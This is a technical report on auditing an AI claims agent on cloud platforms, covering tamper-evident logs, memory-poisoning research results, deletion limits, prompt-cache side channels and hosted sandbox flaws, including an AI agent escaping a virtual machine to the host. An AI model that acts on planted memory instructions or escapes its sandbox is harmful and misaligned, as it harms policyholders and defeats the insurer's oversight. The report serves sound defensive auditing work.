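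The insurer can copy each digest to a system outside AWS as it arrives. If someone at AWS later issued a different digest for the same hour, the insurer would then hold two conflicting documents, both signed by AWS. According to AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation*, the newest digest's signature is in the stored file's metadata, not in the file itself, so an ordinary download may omit it. The insurer also has to save the public keys.

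### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines a chain, Merkle trees and an outside witness in a system built for agents. The recorder intercepts each tool call and saves eight kinds of information: the action the model proposed, the rules that applied, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the documents the agent had consulted, the versions of its code, and any other agent that had requested the action. For approvals, the paper recommends a signature that ties the approver to the specific action. In the burst-pipe claim, this would make an approval much harder to forge.

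The recorder puts the events into a hash chain and groups them into batches, 100 at a time in the main tests. Each batch t has a Merkle root Mₜ, and the recorder links the batches with a second chain:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

It then publishes Rₜ and a link to the previous value on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. Publishing a fingerprint where others can see it and nobody can withdraw it is called anchoring. The events stay private because the operator encrypts each one under a separate key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive just those three keys.

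Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Neither difference would matter to an agent that waits seconds for its model to respond. Anchoring 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself, at the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed.

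They also tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions and counted how often each layer detected it:

| Attack | Plain log | Chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show a second history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions only at the last record, which has no later record to expose them. However, the scores in the middle columns overstate how well the chain detects tampering. The simulated attacker evidently left the other stored hashes alone, because a forger who recomputed the whole chain would have passed the check at every position. Only the anchored version offers real protection against such a forger.

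Most of the tests used artificial workloads, and the only real agent data were 38 events from coding tasks. In one case, a text search of the plain log for the safety check that had applied to a destructive command returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while the recorder's structured fields gave the exact answer. That improvement comes from better-organised records and does not require cryptography.

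Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge four limits. The recorder is not designed to capture every action, so an action that bypasses it leaves no record. After an intruder takes over the recording machine, nobody can trust new entries. If the stored events disappear, the anchor proves that a log existed but cannot restore it. An operator can also delay anchoring to gain time to rewrite the log, unless someone watches for late anchors.

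How often to anchor depends on how busy the agent is. The cost estimate assumes one event per second, so a batch of 100 fills in under two minutes. A claims agent that logged 1,000 events a day would take almost two and a half hours to fill a batch, and an intruder could rewrite anything logged in that period. The insurer could instead anchor every ten minutes, or 144 times a day, for a total of about 33 cents a day.

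The insurer may not need a blockchain. The paper compares it with signed digests, public logs and timestamping authorities (companies that certify when a document existed). A blockchain's main advantage is that two parties in a dispute need not have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. An insurer and its cloud provider already have a contract and can name a timestamping authority in it. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that this may be cheaper and simpler, but they did not test the alternatives against their own system.

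Where the recorder runs matters more. If it runs inside the provider's microVM, a compromised provider could feed it false events from the start. If it runs at the insurer's own gateway, the provider cannot reach it, but the insurer then controls the evidence in any dispute with the provider. Anchoring would help there too, since the insurer could show that it had not rewritten the log after the dispute began. Some designs instead seal the log with special hardware on the provider's machine.

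### What each design still proves

The table assumes that the insurer runs Flight Recorder at its own gateway and checks the fingerprints it saves.

| What has gone wrong | Chain or Merkle log, no outside fingerprint | Chain or Merkle log, fingerprints held outside | Accountable virtual machine | CloudTrail digests | Agent Flight Recorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the provider is honest and competent | The records agree with each other | No change to the records since the last fingerprint | The machine ran the agreed software on the recorded inputs | No change to log files since delivery | No change to gateway records since the last anchor |
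| The provider makes mistakes | Accidental edits and gaps, but perhaps not a lost ending | Also a lost ending or a rollback, if a fingerprint covers the missing part | Any error that changed an outgoing message | Lost or damaged files, but not events that AWS failed to log | What passed through the gateway, for comparison with the provider's log |
| Another tenant is hostile | Nothing about spying; careless changes to the log | Nothing about spying; any change to fingerprinted records | Nothing about spying; interference that changed an outgoing message | Nothing about spying; changes to delivered files | Nothing about spying; calls made through the gateway with the agent's access |
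| The provider's staff or systems are compromised | Nothing, since an intruder can recompute every hash | The history up to the last fingerprint before the intrusion | False outgoing messages, if senders sign the inputs; not the copying of memory | Nothing new, except where the insurer kept earlier digests | The calls that reached the gateway, though an intruder may have sent them |
| The agent is subverted | Little, if the agent can write to the log | Later changes to the log, but not false or missing entries | No fault, but the replay contains the planted instruction | The agent's calls to AWS, where the insurer had enabled logging | The tool calls the agent made through the gateway |

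## Tests of whether agent memory can be inspected, traced and erased

The note about water damage can affect every later claim the policyholder makes, so an auditor has to examine the agent's memory as well as its logs. That memory is stored in several places, and a customer can read only some of them.

| Place | What it holds | Can the customer list or export it? | Can the customer compare it over time? |
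|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation state | Messages and tool results from each session | Yes, until it expires | Yes, from saved exports |
| Sandbox files | Whatever the agent wrote to disk | From inside the session while it lasts; later, only files in persistent storage | Only from copies the customer made |
| Long-term store | Notes that carry over between sessions | Yes, entry by entry | Depends on the provider |
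| Search index | Numerical versions of the notes, for searching by meaning | The customer can search it, but the guides describe no export | Only by repeating the same searches |
| Model-server cache | Partly processed prompts, which speed up later calls | No | No |
| Provider's backups | Copies of stored data | No | No |

Providers differ in how much history of the long-term store they keep. Google keeps revisions for a year by default. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* says the company keeps versions for 30 days, plus the recent versions of any memory still in use, and advises customers who need more history to export it. AWS's *Memory record streaming* says its feed of memory changes includes the text of new and updated entries only if the customer chooses the fuller of two settings. Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service lets customers list, read and delete single entries, but the overview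 of this preview feature mentions no version history. Without one, a customer would have to export the store regularly and compare the copies to see what changed.

Comparing exports works only if the provider shows the insurer the same store it shows the agent. To test this, the insurer's harness can log every entry the agent receives, and the auditor can look for each one in that day's export.

### How often false entries take hold

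An attacker without access to the memory store can still use text in an email or a claim attachment to lead the agent to save a false fact or a harmful instruction, which the agent then treats as its own knowledge. In 2025, Dong and colleagues reported that more than 95% of their hostile entries reached memory and that over 70% of attacks succeeded on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) argues that those tests mostly used idealised settings.

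In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed false entries for longer. They added one hostile passage to one tool result, usually in the first session, and then gave the agent ordinary tasks without interfering again. The table shows their results for GPT-5.6-Luna with five open-source memory systems. "Retrieved" and "acted on" are shares of all later tasks.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved | Acted on | Acted on, with wording tuned to the memory system |
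|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti (a graph of facts) | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta (layered memory) | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora (linked facts and episodes) | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |

Four of the systems almost always stored the hostile text, so the differences between systems came mainly from what each one retrieved and whether the agent obeyed it. Graphiti often kept the text intact, but its searches return short statements of fact that may omit it.

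In longer runs that mixed four kinds of work, the effect faded with time in four systems, but in Letta it stayed at about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions after the attack. When the researchers first filled memory with about 50 harmless conversations, the rate fell to between 0% and 5.3%, because the false entry had to compete with more entries. Even so, the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of runs with Memora. Even a rarely used entry can do harm when an agent handles hundreds of claims, because it has many chances to be used.

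False entries also spread when an agent acts on one and saves a description of what it did that repeats the instruction. In A-MEM, with tuned wording, 63% of the sessions that retrieved hostile content retrieved at least one of these copies. Deleting the original entry would not have removed them.

Models differ greatly in how often they save planted falsehoods to memory. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, planted false statements about a user in documents and asked assistants to process them. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of the statements, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 15 of the 200 meant to influence an agent's actions. When a separate program managed the memory, planted statements were saved and later changed the assistant's behaviour in 41% to 74% of conversation tests.

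The agent's design also affects how vulnerable it is to false memories. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared OpenClaw with Hermes, an agent that loads its saved memory into the prompt at the start of every session. False entries carried over into later sessions in both agents and in every class of attack, but Hermes was much more vulnerable.

None of these figures covers the hosted memory services of AWS or Google. Both services have a model extract facts from conversations, as Mem0 does, and Mem0 was the only system in *MemoryDojo* that often failed to store the hostile text. The AWS and Google services might therefore store such text less often too, but the insurer would do better to test this, for example by putting a harmless false statement in a test attachment and checking whether it turns up in memory.

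### How often defences catch them

In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases, with and without defences. Some attacks used one openly harmful memory entry, some split the harm across several entries that each looked innocent, and some used an entry that did nothing until a particular situation arose, such as a month-end report. Except in the second column, the figures are the percentage of responses that matched what the attacker wanted.

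| Defence | Ordinary tasks answered correctly | All attacks | Direct | Split | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 62.6 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
| Check each new entry for consistency | 93.7 | 20.1 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Have a model judge each new entry | 93.8 | 17.8 | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
| Several defences combined | 93.8 | 10.7 | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |
| Reject text that a model finds improbable | 61.3 | 58.6 | 50.5 | 45.2 | 68.8 |

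Good defences spoiled few answers on ordinary tasks. But the second column measures only how often a defence spoiled an answer, and a filter could reject many harmless entries without spoiling any. Checking each entry when it is written to memory also has a limit that better filters may not remove, because an entry may become harmful only in combination with another. For example, "The new environment has lower latency" is harmless until the agent combines it with an entry that gives an attacker's address for the new environment.

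Hostile text from tools and other agents did more damage than hostile text from users. This suggests that the insurer should apply stricter checks to anything its agent learns from an outside document or a supplier's agent.

A detector can instead look for an attack in the agent's log of tool calls. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested a detector that flags sessions in which the agent looks something up in memory and then sends a message. When memory was the only source of the attacker's address and each lookup was a logged tool call, all 289 eligible successful attacks showed this pattern. Harmless sessions can show it too, for example when an agent looks up a plumber's address and writes to the plumber. Across 13 models, the detector raised false alarms in 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions. If one session in a hundred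 were an attack, at most 3.85% of its alarms would be real.

Leong also tested a rule that flags messages to outside recipients, and it wrongly flagged all 129 legitimate external business emails in the test. Requiring both signs still flagged 45% of them. An earlier version of the paper recommended the pattern as a first filter, but Leong has withdrawn that advice.

The pattern disappears when the harness inserts memories into the prompt automatically, because the agent then makes no tool call to retrieve them. In one set of attacks on GPT-4.1, it appeared in all 80 successful attacks where memory lookups were logged and in none of the 141 where memories were inserted automatically. The insurer's claims agent uses automatic insertion, so its harness should log each retrieval as a separate event, which OpenTelemetry's conventions already allow. Claude Managed Agents needs less work because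 it presents long-term memory as a directory of files. The agent reads and writes these files with ordinary tools, and Anthropic includes those tool calls in the session's event stream.

### What an entry's provenance should include

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends recording a memory entry's provenance, or where it came from, when the agent writes the entry: the source type, the time, the agent responsible, the supporting evidence, how the system transformed that evidence, its confidence and the update history. It also recommends separating raw observations from extracted facts, inferences and revisions. Otherwise, a later auditor can examine only the entry's wording.

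WikiTrace, a research system in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), keeps the raw record of each task unchanged and links every lesson in memory to the run that produced it. In one test, the agent had a stored lesson that a task ended once it had put an object beside a lit lamp. The original run contradicted this, but the agent followed the lesson and failed a task it could solve without any memory. The link lets an agent or auditor check the lesson against the original run and find the mistake.

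An entry with a correct source can still be false. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a booking confirmation that remains authentic after someone cancels the booking. An auditor who traced the water-damage note to a real message from the policyholder would still have to check whether the message was accurate and whether a plumber had since repaired the damage.

Providers record different parts of an entry's provenance. Anthropic identifies the person, service account, access key or session behind each version. When it records a session, it doesn't identify the user who started it, so the insurer needs its own table of users and sessions. On AWS, customers can attach tags to long-term entries, but until June 2026 only the extraction model could fill them in, so a tag giving the source could have been the model's guess. Customers can now supply values that pass through unchanged, according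 to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports strictly consistent metadata for long-term memory* (2026).

### Tracing a wrong claims decision

Suppose that in September, six months after the burst pipe in her kitchen, the policyholder reports a leak in her bathroom. The agent's summary states that the bathroom already had water damage in March, and the claims handler refuses the claim. She complains that her bathroom was dry in March. On Google's service, with good preparation, an auditor could trace the error in four steps:

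1. The harness's log shows that the agent received the note "Kitchen and bathroom have water damage" at the start of the September session.
2. The note has two revisions. On 4 March the service extracted "kitchen has water damage" from session 112. On 9 March it extracted "bathroom has water damage" from session 131 and merged the two. The session numbers come from the insurer's own labels.
3. In the transcript of session 131, the policyholder asks, "Could the water have got into the bathroom too?" The extraction model had turned her question into a fact.
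4. The auditor reruns the September request 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. The summary describes the damage as old in 18 runs with the note and in one run without it.

The last step tests whether the note actually caused the wrong summary. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, define the influence of an entry m as

CMIS(m) = h(q, y) − h(q, f(q, R(q, M ∖ {m})))

Here q is the request, y is the harmful output and h scores how harmful an output is. M is the whole memory, R selects entries from it, and f is the agent. M ∖ {m} is the memory without entry m. If h is 1 for a summary that calls the damage old and 0 otherwise, the averages in the example are 0.90 and 0.05, so the note's influence is 0.85.

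MemAudit combines this score with a search for entries that contradict similar ones. In tests where 15% to 20% of memory was hostile, removing the entries it ranked highest cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 70% to 0% in question answering, and from 83.3% to 0% in a second type of task. Deleting the same number of entries at random left the rates at 74% and 87.3%. For DeepSeek, 10% of the question-answering attacks still worked after the audit. The method is less effective when hostile entries are more common. It can also miss duplicates. If two notes mention the bathroom, removing only one may change nothing, so each gets a score near zero. In that case, the auditor should remove related notes together.

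An insurer that writes its own harness can run this test without the provider's help, using saved copies of the entries. On Claude Managed Agents, it could copy everything in the memory store except the suspect note and attach the copy to a new session.

The trace often breaks at steps two and three, where the provider's model rewrote what the policyholder said. On AWS, merging can delete an old entry and create a new one. The creation message in AWS's feed has no field for the entries that the new one replaces, and the deletion message contains identifiers but no text. The auditor might see these events:

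| Time | Event | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March, 10:02 | Entry 1 created | Kitchen has water damage |
| 9 March, 16:45 | Entry 2 created | Kitchen and bathroom have water damage |
| 9 March, 16:45 | Entry 1 deleted | None |

The timing suggests that entry 2 replaced entry 1, but the feed does not confirm it. If the insurer had attached session numbers as fixed tags, the auditor could look for the conversation behind entry 2. However, a tag identifies only the session, not the sentence the model misread. The insurer should also test which tag remains when AWS merges entries from two sessions.

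The conversation may be gone by then, since a customer can set raw events to expire after as little as one day, according to AWS's *Memory*. If the insurer had chosen 90 days, the March transcript would have expired before the September complaint. The auditor could no longer tell whether the policyholder had said the bathroom was wet, whether an attachment contained planted text, or whether the extraction model had made a mistake. Rerunning the extraction on similar text would not settle the question, because the provider may have changed the model since March.

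The insurer can avoid much of this by writing long-term entries itself. AWS and Google accept entries directly from their customers, so the insurer could save the policyholder's own words with a session and message number. It would then have to remove duplicates and outdated notes itself instead of leaving that to the provider's model. Anthropic's design has a similar advantage because the agent writes the text itself. Anthropic's optional "dreaming" feature, which tidies memory, puts the result in a new store and leaves the original unchanged.

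### Recovering memory from disk and RAM

When an agent runs on a machine that the investigator controls, files and working memory (RAM) can hold information that no log contains. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) examined Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, three programs for running language models locally. The researchers copied the entire disk of a clean virtual machine before and after installing the software and models, then compared the two copies to see what traces the software left. They also captured RAM during conversations, because prompts and temporary settings may never reach the disk. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) applies forensic analysis to OpenClaw.

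A tenant on a managed service usually cannot repeat this, because the provider controls the machine and other customers share it. Tools that capture RAM need administrator rights over the operating system, which the insurer may not have inside a microVM. Even with those rights, the tool would depend on a kernel that the provider maintains, and it would overwrite some of the memory it was meant to save. The insurer would also have to act before AWS ended the idle microVM.

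On a rented virtual machine, the insurer can copy the virtual disk and, if it controls the kernel, capture the RAM. These images would not include the provider's search index, model-server cache or backups. On a managed service, the nearest substitute is to have the harness copy the agent's files to the insurer's storage before each session ends. The insurer could also ask for a contract term that requires the provider to take an image when the insurer reports an incident, although the report would often come too late.

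### Why nobody can prove that no copy remains

The insurer cannot tell from searches, exports or status messages whether a provider asked to erase the burst-pipe conversation deleted every copy or kept one on a disconnected disk. Copying leaves no mark on the original, so even inspecting all the provider's known machines would not rule out another disk elsewhere. Encrypted memory can reduce the number of people able to make such a copy, but it does not reveal what happened to data that had already left the protected machine.

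Deletion interfaces fall far short of proving that an agent's memory was erased. Microsoft's *Delete memories by scope* describes a call that erases all entries for one user and returns a message that the deletion took place. AWS can log when the deletion of a memory store starts and finishes. If the provider is honest, both are useful evidence that it carried out the request, and an error in the log would be worth investigating.

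The insurer can also test deletion itself. It could save an entry containing an invented word, delete the entry, and then list the store, search for the word and ask the agent about it. Finding the word would show that deletion had failed, but the entry could still exist even if the word didn't turn up in any of the three checks.

Some services keep copies by design. Google Cloud keeps revisions for 48 hours after a deletion. Anthropic keeps a memory's versions after the memory itself is deleted, so a customer who wants the text gone sooner has to redact each version. Redaction removes the content and its hash but keeps the record of who changed the memory and when. Removing the hash is sensible because someone could otherwise recover the text by hashing likely sentences about a policyholder until one matched. Anthropic also keeps session transcripts, which are separate from memories, until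 the customer deletes them.

The insurer's own precautions create more copies. A full-text feed of memory changes, a nightly export and a gateway log could each contain the sentence the policyholder wants erased. The insurer needs a list of these places and also has to trace entries the agent derived from the original, such as a summary that combines two claims.

### Destroying the key

Encryption lets the insurer erase copies of data without finding them or trusting anyone to wipe a disk. If the provider stores the data only in encrypted form, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups. This works well against old backups and stolen disks, provided that the encryption is sound and no copy of the key survives.

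It fails in several ordinary situations:

- The provider's service had to decrypt the data in order to use it. Readable copies may remain in a log, a cache or a model company's records.
- The customer controls the key through the provider's own key service. The customer can order its destruction, but has to trust the provider to destroy every copy.
- The key does not cover everything. AWS's *Memory types* warns customers not to put sensitive content in the metadata of conversation events, because the customer's key does not encrypt it. A policyholder's name used as a tag would survive the destruction of the key.
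- One key protects many people's data. If the whole memory store uses the same key, the insurer cannot erase one policyholder without losing all the others.

The insurer could encrypt each policyholder's notes under a separate key before sending them to the store. The provider could then not read the notes, extract facts from them or search them by meaning, so the insurer would have to do that work itself. An easier but partial measure is to store notes under a random number and keep the list linking numbers to people on the insurer's own systems. Deleting a line from that list makes the notes harder to connect to a person, as long as their contents do not identify the person.

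### The OpenAI preservation order

A court can also require a company to keep data that someone has asked it to delete. In a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times and other publishers, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to preserve "output log data that would otherwise be deleted". According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), the order was meant to establish whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement.

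The order affected people who were not involved in the lawsuit. *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* (Willison, 2025) reported that it covered temporary chats and outputs to paying API customers. OpenAI had previously kept those customers' outputs for 30 days. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called the order an "overreach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data*.

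On 9 October 2025, the court approved an agreement between OpenAI and the news publishers. Under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI's general duty to preserve new data ended as of 26 September. MLex reported that OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to continue preserving outputs from certain accounts. OpenAI said the remaining material was limited user data from April to September 2025, and that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it for legal purposes.

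Suppose an American insurer's agent used OpenAI's API that June, and the insurer had told policyholders that OpenAI deleted outputs after 30 days. The order made that statement false even though the insurer had changed no settings, and the outputs already preserved remained on hold after the order ended. An insurer cannot exclude such orders by contract. Its privacy notice should list legal holds as an exception to any deletion period, and its agent should leave names and policy numbers out of prompts unless the model needs them.

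## Tests of the separation between tenants

The insurer might never find out if another customer of the same provider read the burst-pipe conversation, whereas a court order to keep data leaves a public record. The insurer therefore needs evidence about the barriers between customers before a leak happens.

### How providers keep customers apart

Providers use four main methods. Under each of them, customers still share something.

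| Method | How it separates customers | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel gives each customer's programs their own view of files, processes and network | The kernel itself and all the hardware |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | An extra program handles most system calls, so the customer's code rarely reaches the host's kernel | The host's kernel, through a narrower opening, and all the hardware |
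| MicroVM, such as Firecracker | Each session gets its own kernel on virtual hardware | The hypervisor, the host's kernel and all the hardware |
| Dedicated host | The provider reserves a whole physical machine for one customer | The control plane, network and storage services |

Containers on the same machine share a kernel, so one flaw in it can expose every customer on that machine. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) cites a survey that lists more than 200 weaknesses in container software. The paper also reports that the largest model-hosting companies typically rely on microVMs or user-space kernels, while much open-source agent software runs in ordinary Docker containers for speed and compatibility.

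A dedicated host keeps other customers off the machine, but the insurer's own sessions still share it, so separating one policyholder's session from another's depends on one of the other three methods. Confidential virtual machines are designed to prevent the provider from reading a session's memory, which none of these four methods does.

### Timing the model's cache

The claims agent sends its transcripts to a model service that many other organisations use, so keeping them private depends on that service's separation between customers as well as the host's. The model service is the only shared layer whose separation an ordinary customer can test.

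Before a model writes a reply, it has to process the whole prompt. Providers save the results in a prompt cache. If a later prompt begins with exactly the same text, the service reuses the saved results and the reply starts sooner.

If all customers share one cache, a stranger who sends a guess and gets an unusually quick reply learns that somebody recently sent the same text, but not who sent it. Still, someone who had obtained the insurer's standing instructions could confirm that a company was using them, and might be able to test guesses about the text that follows.

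Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, turned this difference in speed into a statistical test. The insurer could run a version of it with two accounts of its own, A and B:

1. Account A sends a long prompt of random letters, which no other customer is likely to have sent.
2. Account B sends a prompt that begins with the same letters, and the insurer measures how long the reply takes to start. Call this a hit trial, since a shared cache would speed it up.
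3. Account B sends a fresh random prompt of the same length, and the insurer measures that too. Call this a miss trial.
4. The insurer repeats all this with new letters until it has 250 timings of each kind.

The null hypothesis is that both sets of timings come from the same distribution, as they should if account B cannot use what account A left in the cache. Gu and colleagues checked this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between the two sets:

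D = max over t of |F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)|

Here F(t) is the share of timings that are no longer than t. If the reply had started within 400 milliseconds in 80% of the hit trials but only 45% of the miss trials, D would be at least 0.35. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true, and Gu and colleagues required it to be below 10⁻⁸. With 250 timings on each side, D must be at least roughly 0.28 to meet that threshold, so the example would count as a detection. Such a strict threshold makes a false accusation from random noise very unlikely.

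The insurer should first run the test with account A in both roles. If that finds no cache, then finding no shared cache between A and B is only weak evidence that the accounts are separated, because there may be no cache at all or the test may be unable to detect one.

Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers and detected caching at eight, seven of which shared the cache among all their users. At least five providers then made changes. The test missed a cache at DeepSeek, so providers where it detected no caching may still have used caching.

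### What later audits found

Gu and colleagues ran their tests in autumn 2024. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) repeated the test in November and December 2025 on one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks, and found no sharing between accounts that called these companies directly.

The separation failed when the same requests went through OpenRouter, a relay that forwards customers' prompts to many model companies. OpenRouter uses its own credentials by default, so each model company sees all of OpenRouter's customers as a single customer. Fahey found sharing between OpenRouter accounts for all three companies. The sharing disappeared when each account supplied its own key for the model company.

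Timing alone revealed the sharing at Fireworks but would have missed it at Groq and OpenAI. The evidence for those two came from a field in the reply that gives the number of tokens (words or word fragments) the service read from its cache. For OpenAI, the field showed sharing in only 4.8% of requests, well below the 50% threshold Fahey had set for a detection. Fahey counted it anyway, which is reasonable because random prompts should never match another customer's.

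*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai et al., 2026) describes a test that uses this field and needs only four requests. The table shows how many cached tokens two relays reported when both customers shared one credential and when each had its own.

| Request | Sender | Text | Shared credential | Separate credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer A | New random text | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Customer B | The same text | 1,408 | 0 |
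| 3 | Customer A | The same text | 1,408 | 1,408 |
| 4 | Customer B | Different random text | 0 | 0 |

The third request shows that the cache still held the text. If that request also returned zero cached tokens, the test would be inconclusive, because the text might not have been in the cache when B sent its request. The fourth request shows that the service does not report cached tokens for every prompt.

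Sun and colleagues ran five open-source relays in front of OpenAI and Anthropic. None gave each customer a separate credential by default, and with a shared credential all five let one customer detect another's text. In August 2026, they also considered 28 heavily used models on OpenRouter. Twelve showed sharing on at least one route, one tested negative, 11 were inconclusive and four remained untested. Counting the inconclusive models as clean would have raised the number of clean models from one to twelve.

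The insurer should therefore test the route its agent actually uses. A software company that sells claims agents to several insurers might send all their prompts through one relay, even if each insurer has its own login. Anthropic separates caches by workspace when customers call it directly, but allows only 100 workspaces per organisation, so a relay with more than 100 customers also needs another way to separate them. One way is to attach a customer identifier to every request and make sure that no later step drops it. Sun and colleagues estimate that this would raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5% if customers could still share the public part of their prompts.

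A shared cache mostly lets a stranger confirm text they already have. On one commercial route, Sun and colleagues went further and recovered eight consecutive words, but they had planted the words themselves, and each came from a known list of four. That amounts to 16 bits of information, far less than an attacker would need to recover to read an unknown conversation.

The insurer can also protect itself by starting its standing instructions with a long, secret random string. A match has to start at the first word, so a stranger who doesn't know the string can't match anything after it. The insurer's own sessions can still share cached work. The string should be different for each application and must not appear in replies.

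### How a timing test can miss a shared cache

A timing test can find no sign of a shared cache for reasons other than separation between tenants. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that on a busy server, waiting time far exceeds the time the cache saves, so hits look as slow as misses. A test may therefore detect sharing in a quiet period but miss it when the server is busy.

Replies to cached prompts also start sooner when more of the text matches. In *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), they started in 22% of the usual time when 2,119 tokens matched, and in 37% when 1,447 did. The paper also warns that testers can easily use supposedly fresh prompts that are already cached, which makes both sets of timings look alike, so the test appears to find no sharing.

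In Fahey's data, the token counts showed that the cache was working when one OpenAI account repeated its own prompts, but the timings did not differ significantly (p = 0.13). A timing test that finds no difference between two OpenAI accounts is therefore weak evidence by itself that they do not share a cache, and the conclusion depends mostly on the token counts.

A defence against snooping can also mislead an auditor. The safest defence gives each user a separate cache, but then text that users have in common can't be cached once and reused for all of them. *Mirage* (2026) proposes keeping the shared cache and disguising the timing of replies when requests look like probing. This may protect customers well, but an auditor's requests would also look like probing, so a timing test would not detect that the provider still shared its cache.

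### Flaws in hosted sandboxes

Cache tests provide no evidence about the sandbox in which the agent runs its code. Public evidence on that comes mainly from security researchers, who attack sandboxes in their own accounts and report the flaws to the provider. BeyondTrust (2026) tested the code interpreter in AWS's AgentCore, and Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Unit 42, tested Google's Agent Engine. Varonis (2026) found a flaw in Dialogflow CX, Google's service for building chatbots. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes a flaw that the start-up AIR found in Vercel Sandbox.

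Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) and SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* cover virtual machines on researchers' own computers. The table compares both kinds of test.

| What researchers tested | What a customer could expect | What failed | Did it cross customers? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore code interpreter (BeyondTrust) | "Complete isolation" in sandbox mode | Code could still exchange data with the outside world through address lookups | No; the customer's own data could leave | AWS revised its documentation, then closed the route by April 2026 |
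| Google Agent Engine (Unit 42) | An agent limited to the access it needs | Default permissions gave a compromised agent far wider access | Not between customers, but it reached restricted files in a project that Google owns | Unit 42 shared its findings |
| Dialogflow CX (Varonis) | Permission to edit one agent affects only that agent | Agents with custom code shared an environment, so one could take over the rest | No; it stayed within one customer's project | Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and resolved the flaw in June |
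| Vercel Sandbox (Smalley) | Traffic only to approved addresses | Data could leave by way of an approved server | No; the customer's own data could leave | No fix when the report appeared in October 2026 |
| Ordinary virtual machine (Trail of Bits) | Programs inside cannot reach the host | An AI agent reached the host by combining software flaws | No other customers on the machine | Developers have fixed some of the flaws |
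| Firecracker microVM (Trail of Bits) | The same | The agent froze the host but did not get out | No other customers on the machine | Newer Linux versions already had the fixes |
| Claude Cowork's local virtual machine (SC Media UK) | The same | A kernel flaw let the agent reach the user's Mac | No other customers on the machine | Linux developers fixed the flaw; Anthropic now runs Cowork in the cloud by default |

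None of the four disclosures about hosted services showed one customer reading another's data. This is only weak evidence that customers are well separated, because researchers can safely attack only accounts they own or have permission to attack, and they have good reason to stop before reaching a stranger's data. Failures between customers may therefore be more common than the published cases suggest.

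For the insurer, the more immediate problem is data leaving its own sandbox. If planted text had subverted the claims agent, the agent could have sent policy records out of a code interpreter that AWS described as completely isolated. In the Vercel case, the sandbox never contacted the unauthorised server directly, so a log of its connections would have shown only an approved address. AIR found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, but could not rule it out.

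To exploit the Dialogflow flaw, an attacker needed permission to edit one of the customer's agents, so The Hacker News (2026) concluded that the likely attacker was a malicious insider or someone who had taken over a developer's account. With that permission, the attacker could read live conversations on the other agents and send messages in their name.

The customer had little chance of noticing this in the environment itself. Google ran the shared environment, and SecurityWeek quotes Varonis as saying that it lay outside the victim's scope. According to eWeek's *Google Dialogflow CX Flaw Shows AI Chatbots Need Stronger Access Controls*, Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google resolved it about seven months later. Neither company knew of any customers harmed by attackers.

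An auditor who looks up such flaws should check the date of each report. The OECD incident monitor's entry on AgentCore, *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration via DNS*, describes the flaw as unpatched, but BeyondTrust reported in its 22 April update that AWS has since closed the route.

### AI agents that attack their own virtual machines

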